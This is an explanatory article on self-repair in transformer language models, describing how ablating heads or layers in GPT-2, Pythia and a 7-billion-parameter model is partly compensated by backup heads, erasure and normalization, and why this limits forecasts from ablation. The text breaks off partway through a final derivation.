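# Self-repair in language models: how compensation for removed components limits the prediction of ablation results

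## What removing a component measures

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model to partly compensate when a researcher disables one of its internal parts. Researchers routinely disable a part to learn what it does, by measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. The predictions often worsen less than the part's own contribution would suggest, because other parts change their outputs once it is gone. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that some parts of GPT-2 Small contributed to a task only after the parts that normally performed it had been disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters.

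### How a model adds up its prediction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The models in this literature are transformers, in which attention layers alternate with layers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). The transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which all layers pass their results to later ones. A layer "reads from" the stream by matrix multiplication and "writes to" it by addition.

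An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head moves information between tokens by computing a weight for each earlier token and adding a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector. An MLP layer works on one token's vector at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the vector and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the stream. A component is any layer, head or neuron whose output a researcher can change separately.

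After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

For that reason, many experiments measure the difference between two logits. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to the store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference, or margin, which is Mary's logit minus John's. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small had a mean margin of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times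 as probable as the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend logit difference over probability because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, whereas adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next.

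Since the residual stream is a sum, and the final matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, the answer's logit is nearly a sum as well:

$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i C_i \cdot w$$

Here $C_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last token, $w$ is the pattern in the stream that raises the answer's logit, and $\sigma$ is the scale that normalization divides by. Each term is the component's direct effect, the amount it adds to the answer's logit by itself. The "nearly" is needed because $\sigma$ depends on the size of the whole vector, so altering one component slightly rescales every other term. McGrath and colleagues deal with this by fixing $\sigma$ at its value in the undisturbed run. Leaving normalization out is cruder. For a set of neurons in GPT-2, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares these cruder readings with direct effects measured by intervention,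 and the two agreed in pattern but not in magnitude. The cruder readings are therefore good enough for finding the neurons that matter, but less reliable for measuring how much they matter.

### Ways of taking a component out

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run, and three replacements are common. Even deleting an attention head from a sum amounts to replacing its output with zero.

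Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and suggested this might be because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. The average keeps what the sentences share and loses what varies. If a head outputs a name, its average still indicates that there is a name but not which one. The reference set therefore determines what mean ablation removes. Theirs kept the grammar of the test sentences but used three unrelated names, so that no single name was the right answer.

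Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it gave on a different input. This keeps the output within the range the model normally produces, but the result depends on which input the researcher drew. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts, and the results differed greatly from one to the next.

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal outputs, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of those outputs overwritten by the saved version, and measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Copying from an altered prompt into the original one tests whether the component was necessary for the original answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether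 it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results for the same component, and the measured effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of replacement.

### Direct effect and total effect

A change in a head's output can reach the answer's logit along two routes. It can pass straight down the residual stream to the end, or it can alter what later components compute. The direct effect counts only the first route, and the total effect counts both:

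$$\text{total effect} = \text{logit}(\text{head replaced, later components recomputed}) - \text{logit}(\text{intact})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{logit}(\text{head replaced, later components frozen}) - \text{logit}(\text{intact})$$

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure the total, direct and indirect effects of replacing a head's output. For the total effect, the output is replaced where it arises and the rest of the model runs on the result. For the direct effect, the model runs unchanged, then the head's output is subtracted from the final residual stream and the replacement is added. For the indirect effect, the output is replaced where it arises and the original is swapped back in at the end, so that the change affects only the later components.

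Researchers use "direct effect" both for what a head contributes to the answer's logit (say, +0.5) and for the change when they remove that contribution (−0.5). If the replacement adds nothing to the logit, the two figures differ only in sign.

A component can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. Anything computed at an earlier token can influence the next prediction only through an attention head that carries it to the last position, so its direct effect is zero. Components in early layers also tend to affect the prediction through later ones.

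McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a component with a direct effect had a total effect smaller than that direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removal destroys what the component added to the logit and may also break later components that used its output. This expectation assumes that later components never contribute more to the answer's logit after losing an input.

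### Self-repair as a difference

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two effects into a definition:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is the measured change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They replace its output with one from an unrelated text, which contributes close to zero to that token, so the head's direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing else in the model changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes later in the model made up three fifths of the loss.

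The 0.3 is a net figure. One later head's direct effect might rise by 0.5 while another's falls by 0.2. Self-repair equals the sum of the changes in all later components' direct effects plus a term for the change in normalization, because the logit can change only through direct effects or normalization.

Self-repair can also be negative. If removing the same head lowers the logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, and the later components have done worse without their usual input, as McGrath and colleagues had expected. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. A negative value means something different for a head that worked against the right answer. If its direct effect was −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is again −0.3, but now the later components have cancelled part of a gain, which is compensation. Self-repair is sometimes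 positive and larger than the head's original direct effect, and the model then does better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the definition covers only the repair of direct effects. For example, an early head may work entirely by supplying information to later heads, so its direct effect is near zero. If a second early head supplies the same information once the first is removed, the logit hardly changes. The formula then gives a self-repair of about zero, even though the second head compensated completely.

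### Redundancy, backup and erasure

Three different arrangements inside a model can keep its answer the same after a component is removed. The numbers in this table are invented, but the arithmetic follows the definition above. In each row, the ablated head had a direct effect of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Other component, before | Other component, after | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
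| Redundancy | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Erasure | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Components are redundant when several of them do the same work all the time. Removing one takes away its full contribution, and the answer survives only because the others provide enough margin. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from vision-language models, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer that fits prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 flipped the prediction, ablating any one alone did not. Single removals still reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 across the models studied, so the heads were contributing throughout. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Redundancy and self-repair both keep an answer from flipping,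 so a count of flipped answers cannot rule out some repair on top of the redundancy. Comparing the size of the loss with the direct effect can distinguish the two.

A backup component contributes little while the main components work and more once they are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure this by ablating a candidate once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and recording how much its effect grows. They also prove that the second ablation is sometimes necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score built from these can tell them apart.

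In erasure, a later component responds to what an earlier one wrote by writing in the opposite direction. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net $0.3x$. If ablating the first component also removes the second's response, the logit drops by only $0.3x$. The formula then gives $0.7x$ of self-repair, though no component has added anything to replace the lost contribution. This loss of the opposing contribution is called anti-erasure. Rushing and Nanda's definition of erasure requires the later component to respond to the earlier one, so it excludes cases where a third component drives both contributions and the two have no causal link to each other.

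The last two rows of the table end in the same numbers, so recording only the logit after a removal cannot distinguish backup from erasure. That requires measuring what the other component contributed before the removal. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 XL in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They identified the heads that suppress the answer in the intact model and counted their effect separately. When they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of that and the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The 0.51, which they label "backup", is a net total over all heads and MLP layers outside the two identified groups, so it may well include some erasure by components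 they had not identified.

Researchers disagree about whether true backup is common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that apparent self-repair is a fixed opposition that was already operating before the ablation.

### From importance to size

In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One common measure, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), is the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text minus its error at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from earlier text.

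Researchers have traced much of in-context learning to particular types of attention head, and the standard check is to remove those heads. Self-repair is a tolerable problem when the goal is only to decide whether a head belongs to the mechanism. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in the measured effect seldom changes which ones are identified. Such errors matter more when predicting the size of a behavior. If ablating a set of heads reduces the in-context learning score by a third, those heads may have supplied a third of it. They may also have supplied much more, with the rest of the model compensating, or less, with later components failing because they lacked their usual input. It remains an open question whether researchers can use sufficiently careful removal experiments to predict how large a behavior will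 be.

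## Backup heads in one well-studied circuit

The first reported case of self-repair came from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Wang and colleagues call the task of completing them indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing word, "Mary". The subject, "John", occurs twice. They wrote 15 templates of this kind, filled them with random names, places and objects, and used each one with the two names in either order. A model can complete every such sentence correctly by listing the names, dropping any that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains.

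They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that carry out something like this rule. They found a circuit (a subset of a model's components that accounts for a particular behavior) containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's output with the output it gave when the sentence contained three unrelated names. They kept every other attention head's output unchanged, so the replacement reached only one chosen destination, such as the final logits or the input of a particular later head. A sharp drop in the margin meant that this connection mattered. Repeating this from the logits back toward the early layers gave the sequence below. Two numbers identify a head, its layer and its place in the layer, both counted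 from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The sequence starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads obtain the same information by a longer route. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes information about "John" onto the word after it, "went". An induction head at the second "John" matches that information and attends to "went". In ordinary repeated text, an induction head would then make "went" more likely as the next word. In this circuit, later heads use its output to detect that the name is repeated and to locate its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns one use into the other.

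Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with "S" for subject) carry this information to the last token, "to", and their output makes later heads attend less to "John". They send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences that reversed or scrambled one signal at a time. The resulting margins came close to

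$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the signal refers to an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals gave a margin of −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

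Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) write the answer. At the last token they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by passing names through the heads' weights alone. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, against less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they read. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the model's loss when its guess is wrong.

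### The name-mover knockout

Every type of head in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once by mean ablation, averaging over the three-name sentences separately for each template. The margin fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38, far less than expected with no name movers left to copy "Mary".

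They then repeated path patching on the damaged model to find which heads were now writing the answer. Heads that had helped slightly before the removal had become the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, had switched to supporting it. Both changes helped maintain the margin.

Wang and colleagues gave the label "backup name mover" to eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose direct effect on the margin after the knockout exceeded 2%. They describe the selection as arbitrary, and the eight are a mixed group:

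- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers, both in where they attend and in what they write.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- One (11.2) attends more to the first "John" and writes mainly in favor of "John", which ought to lower the margin.
- One (9.7) attends to the second "John". The appendix describes it as writing negatively, while the main text describes a head that copies the name.

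Two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their output in response to the knockout. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 on the same input, and 10.0 is in a later layer, so removing those three heads cannot alter what 9.0 and 9.7 write. For these two, "backup" refers to a larger measured effect from the same output, which is possible because later MLP layers may process it differently and the final normalization may rescale it.

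Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this, and they said that both the reason for the effect and its mechanism were unclear.

### A replication with a larger loss

In 2026, Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads from the same model and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after.

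| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| **Total margin, all components** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

MLP layers and other terms make up the small remainder. The predicted loss from direct contributions was nearly the whole margin, but the actual loss was about a ninth of that.

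The eight backups account for only about half of the recovery. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, which as a group went from opposing the answer to supporting it. Gong and colleagues do not divide that group further, but it includes the negative name movers, which probably explain much of the change. When the researchers ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose after the removal, head 10.7, a negative name mover, was repeatedly among the top eight.

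To test whether the backups' extra output mattered, they also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the extra output accounts for part of the repair. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution. Other heads may have compensated for some of the loss, and normalization could still amplify the frozen outputs.

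The loss of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues found. Gong and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, but the two protocols differ in several ways that might explain it.

One difference between the experiments is the sentences they used. Gong and colleagues used a single template with the names in one order, 96 sentences at a time, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates in both orders. This probably explains why the margin was 2.57 in the first experiment and 3.56 in the second before anything was removed from the model. A loss of 0.28 from a margin of 3.56 would be 8%, so the smaller starting margin alone accounts for about half of the gap between the two percentages.

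The two studies also differ in what replaces a head's output. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of the output that later components may rely on. They tried mean ablation in another experiment but reported only how well their method ranked the backups, not the change in margin. Wang and colleagues defined their knockouts for a head at a particular token, whereas Gong and colleagues ablated the whole head.

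Some of the gap may be variation between runs. In a second experiment in the same 2026 paper, also with zero ablation, the margin fell 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36.

In every version, GPT-2 Small could do the task without its three name movers. But the size of the loss varied by a factor of two, even though the model and heads were the same and the task was nearly the same.

### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

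Backup heads also complicate the usual way of checking a circuit. Wang and colleagues removed every head outside the circuit, measured the average margin $F(C)$ of the remaining circuit $C$, and compared it with the margin $F(M)$ of the whole model $M$. The difference was 0.46, and the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's margin. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit's margin matches the model's.

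They then built a simpler circuit with no backups and no negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 of the whole model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit. Backups contribute little while the name movers work, so removing them hardly changes the result of a test on an otherwise undamaged circuit.

To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues introduced a second criterion, completeness. The circuit and the model should continue to match when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads, this quantity should be small:

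$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. If $K$ is the three name movers, the whole model still has its backups, so its margin stays at about 3.4. The simpler circuit has lost the only heads that wrote the answer, so its margin drops and the difference between the two is large. Wang and colleagues explain the general case with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but we cannot use it to predict what the model does when that circuit is disabled.

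A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They chose subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The circuit with backups passed the random and whole-class tests, while the simpler circuit did noticeably worse on both. Both circuits failed the greedy test. For the full circuit, the search found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the subsets had in common.

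Adding the eight backups may therefore have only partly fixed the failure that had led to their discovery, and it left other failures that no one had thought to look for. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the model and the circuit and compared how far the margin fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 when the circuit lacked the backups and by 0.30 when it included them. The remaining difference fits the finding that about half of the recovery comes from heads outside the eight.

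A circuit that matches the intact model has been tested in only one condition. It predicts the effect of removing a component only if it includes the heads that matter after the removal, and researchers found those heads by performing the removal.

### Whether backups are a special kind of head

Most of the evidence suggests that backup heads do the same work as the name movers, but less of it on these sentences, rather than being spares held in reserve as the word "backup" implies.

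The backup heads are active even in the intact model, where together they contribute 0.57 to the margin. When Gong and colleagues removed only the backups, the margin fell by 0.30. Removing only the name movers lowered it by 0.28. Judged by removal alone, the backups would seem to matter slightly more than the name movers, although the name movers' direct contribution is more than four times as large.

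Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also move names on a broader range of text, with no heads removed. On this account, the backups are always able to move names but do little of it in IOI sentences, because the name movers have already moved the name.

Rushing and Nanda also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backups began to move names. They conclude that both groups probably respond to a common signal that a name needs moving, and that the name movers usually remove this signal once they have acted on it. They offer this as support for what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers each correct whatever is still missing. If that is right, compensation needs no special mechanism, because a later head is just responding to a task that is still undone.

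The evidence for both observations is limited. Rushing and Nanda give no numbers or figures for either, and they credit other researchers with some of the preliminary results behind that part of their paper. As they point out, the input experiment is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between the name movers and the backups, so the backups might have reacted to the loss of something else in between.

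The layers do not fit their account neatly either, since it places the name movers in earlier layers than the backups. That is true of 11.2 and 11.9, but 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and read exactly the same vector. Head 9.0 reads the stream before 9.6 writes to it, so a signal erased by the name movers cannot explain why 9.0 contributes less than 9.6. The difference must come from the heads' own weights.

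Backup head 10.6 already attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.29 in the intact model, but it adds only 0.07 to the margin. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, its contribution tripled to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near 0.01. The extra 0.14 is only about an eighth of what the eight backups gained as a group, and no single head replaced the name movers.

The eight backup heads show the same attention pattern as a group. In the intact model, they attend from the last token to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.19, against 0.03 for other heads. Gong and colleagues used such signs to identify likely backups in advance. They took heads that attend to the indirect object and whose weights copy names, and set aside the three with the largest direct contributions, which were the three known name movers. After they excluded heads that came too close to those three,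 five weak contributors remained. Three of the five were on the original list of backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. When the researchers removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the five rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for otherwise similar heads. This suggests that the list of eight is incomplete, and that a backup is often just a weaker name mover.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for heads with this ability without running the model at all. They multiply a head's weights by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits:

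$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

Here $E$ holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, $W_{VO}$ is the part of the head that determines what it writes given what it attends to, and $U$ is the final matrix that produces logits. The entry of $M$ in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it reads token $s$. When a name-copying head reads a name, that same name should get the highest score. For GPT-2 models, Elhelo and Geva counted a head as a name copier if it passed this test for at least 15% of the names they tried. To find heads that suppress names, they applied the same test to $-M$.

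In GPT-2 Small, the method found all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified, plus 25 heads with similar operations that earlier studies had not reported. Together these 30 heads make up about a fifth of the model's 144 heads, though the 15% threshold is lenient. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found 46 such heads beyond those already known.

$M$ describes what a head would write about a token it attended to, but not where the head attends, so a head may not use an ability found in its weights. Elhelo and Geva caution that the additional heads may play no part in the IOI circuit. Their tests in other models did support the scores. In Llama-3.1 8B, heads' name-copying scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often their actual outputs promoted the name. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the name-copying heads cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100%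 to 24%, while zeroing the same number of random heads left it at 100%. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks did not drop.

Many heads can copy names, so the small loss in the knockout is less surprising. The distinction between name movers, backups and other heads also looks like a matter of degree, with the boundaries set by the 2% threshold and the sentences Wang and colleagues used.

### One small model and one kind of sentence

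Gong and colleagues note that a documented list of backup heads exists only for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on this task. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium and again found a few heads that acted directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. They concluded that the larger model was doing something more complicated.

The wording of the sentence seems to matter less than its structure. When Gong and colleagues tried two other phrasings, in which one person "handed" or "passed" an object to another, their method identified the backups about as well. But in all of these sentences one name occurs twice and the other once. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", the margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra mention of John slightly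 raised the margin. In the sentences with two Marys, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the description of the circuit does not cover. The 5% and 11% figures do not measure how well the model would perform without its name movers on sentences like these.

MLP layers are another gap in the circuit, because Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout their main experiments. In early tests, the model could do the task with any one MLP layer removed except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. Something in those later layers is necessary, but the circuit does not identify it.

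Anyone who assumed that the circuit's other heads are repaired at the same rate as the name movers would badly underestimate the effect of removing those other heads. Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads reduced the 2.57 margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34, over four times the loss from removing the name movers. Rushing and Nanda say that, anecdotally, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair. They suggest that some operations may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and others too complex for several heads to duplicate. The circuit's structure is another reason. The S-inhibition heads supply information that both the name movers and any backups resembling them need, so removing the S-inhibition heads impairs both groups.

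## How much compensation occurs across layers, heads and ordinary text

The name-mover knockout involved one small model and one type of sentence. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer of a much larger model in turn while it completed factual statements, and Rushing and Nanda replaced single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. Both studies found that compensation is common. Its size followed a fairly regular pattern at some depths in the layer study, but it varied so much between heads and between tokens in the head study that Rushing and Nanda doubted any simple rule could describe it.

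### Replacing whole layers

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model with 32 attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before a fact the model knows, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They measured the logit of the model's top-ranked next token minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

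Each experiment measured every layer's direct effect on the answer in two runs, one intact and one altered. In the altered run, one layer's output at the last token was replaced with its output on a different prompt, and the rest of the model responded to the change. Layers before the replaced one have the same output in both runs, so any difference in a later layer is a response to the replacement. Each experiment used 15 replacement prompts and averaged the 15 effects. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and then measures a single effect.

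To get one number for each removal, they added up the changes in all later layers. When attention layer $k$ is removed from a model with $L$ layers, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect after the removal minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at $k$ because MLP layer $k$ reads the residual stream after attention layer $k$ has written to it.

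In the examples McGrath and colleagues plotted, one of which removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after the removal, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. They named the increase in the later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the removal still does some damage on average.

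They considered these examples largely anecdotal, so they repeated the measurement for every layer on every prompt. Direct and total effects were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The last layers had direct effects, but few layers came after them that could respond.

Compensation followed the direct effect closely only at intermediate depths. The fit was best at attention layer 23, where a straight line relating the two explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The slope of the line at each layer gives the share of the loss that later layers restored. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was partial. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the loss.

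The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues removed earlier layers, later attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22, the change in the MLP layers predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers opposing the answer less. The paper credits the 92% to the Hydra effect, but attention layers taking over accounted for hardly any of the compensation at that layer.

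### Two ways to get a total effect of zero

McGrath and colleagues used two toy functions to show why a removal can leave the output unchanged. An input $u$ enters the model, and a first component passes it on as $x = u$. A later component adds $f$, so the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

The researcher then removes the first component by setting $x = 0$. The output stays the same under either of these rules:

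$$\text{erasure:}\quad f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair:}\quad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Rule | $f$, intact | $y$, intact | $f$, with $x = 0$ | $y$, with $x = 0$ | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Self-repair | $0$ | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | $0$ |

The direct effect of the removal is also the same in both cases. Setting $x$ to zero while holding $f$ at its intact value lowers the output by $u$. Measurements of only these two effects would therefore show a direct loss of $u$ and full compensation under either rule.

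The two models still behave differently. Under erasure the output is always zero, so the first component never affects it. Under self-repair the output is $u$ whether or not the first component is removed, and in the intact model the first component supplies all of it. Self-repair also requires the later component to get $u$ by a route that does not pass through $x$. Weakening the first component instead of removing it would distinguish the two rules. With $x = u/2$, erasure still gives zero, while the self-repair rule as written gives $u/2 + u$, which is more than the intact output.

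McGrath and colleagues found these functions surprisingly good descriptions of what they saw in the real model, although the real responses were incomplete.

### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues left open whether compensation occurs across all the text a model trains on, and whether it would look different for single heads. Rushing and Nanda studied both questions, mainly in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large mixed dataset called The Pile. They ran the model on 1 million tokens of that dataset and recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. They then replaced the heads' outputs, one head at a time, with outputs from unrelated text and recorded how the same logit changed. They did the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, with fewer tokens for the largest models.

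If nothing compensates for an ablated head, the logit falls by the head's direct effect. For many of Pythia-1B's heads it fell by less, so compensation was partial. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalization can respond because no components follow.

A typical head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly covers tokens where it did very little. Rushing and Nanda therefore also averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens (20,000 out of a million) where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed repair on these tokens. The repair was incomplete on average, and its size differed between heads in the same layer. Rushing and Nanda say their results rule out a claim such as "later components restore 70% of every late head's direct effect".

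Repair varied even more between tokens. In plots of 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but individual tokens were scattered widely around that average. Heads 23.1 and 20.14 showed no clear relationship between direct effect and the change in the logit. This is unsurprising for a head that contributes little, but 20.14 had substantial direct effects. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair some heads like this one almost completely. On some tokens, the repair even exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the weak correlations in the layer study came from removing a whole layer, but removing a single head did not give cleaner results.

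This scatter also makes it hard to state repair as a percentage. Suppose a head contributes 0.01 logits on some token and the later components add 0.2 after its removal. The repair is 2,000% of the loss, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To avoid this, Rushing and Nanda used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and set percentages below 0 to 0 and those above 100 to 100. But an average of 30% calculated this way could mean that later changes repaired 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda raise the second possibility for their own figure of about 30% for the final normalization.

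### Why a good average is a poor forecast

The two studies differ in what they removed and in which text they used.

| | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Part replaced | One whole attention or MLP layer | One attention head |
| Text | 1,209 factual prompts | Up to 1 million tokens of mixed text |
| Logit tracked | The model's top-ranked token | The token that came next in the text |
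| Main averages | Each layer, over all prompts | Each head, over its top 2% of tokens |

The layer study shows where in the model compensation arises, but only for one kind of task and only on prompts that the model answers correctly. Because a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, compensation that is regular when a whole layer is removed can be irregular when individual heads are removed. The head study shows that compensation occurs on general text and after the removal of a single head. Its averages over the 2% of tokens where a head most strongly supports the right answer may not hold for the other 98%. Neither study measures the repair of indirect effects.

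The figure of 92% at layer 23 might seem to promise accurate forecasts, but it describes the compensation, and a forecaster wants the loss that remains. Suppose that the slope at that layer was 0.7, the typical value for the middle layers, and ignore normalization. If the removed layer had a direct effect of DE on some prompt, then

$$\text{total effect} \approx -\text{DE} + (0.7\,\text{DE} + e) = -0.3\,\text{DE} + e$$

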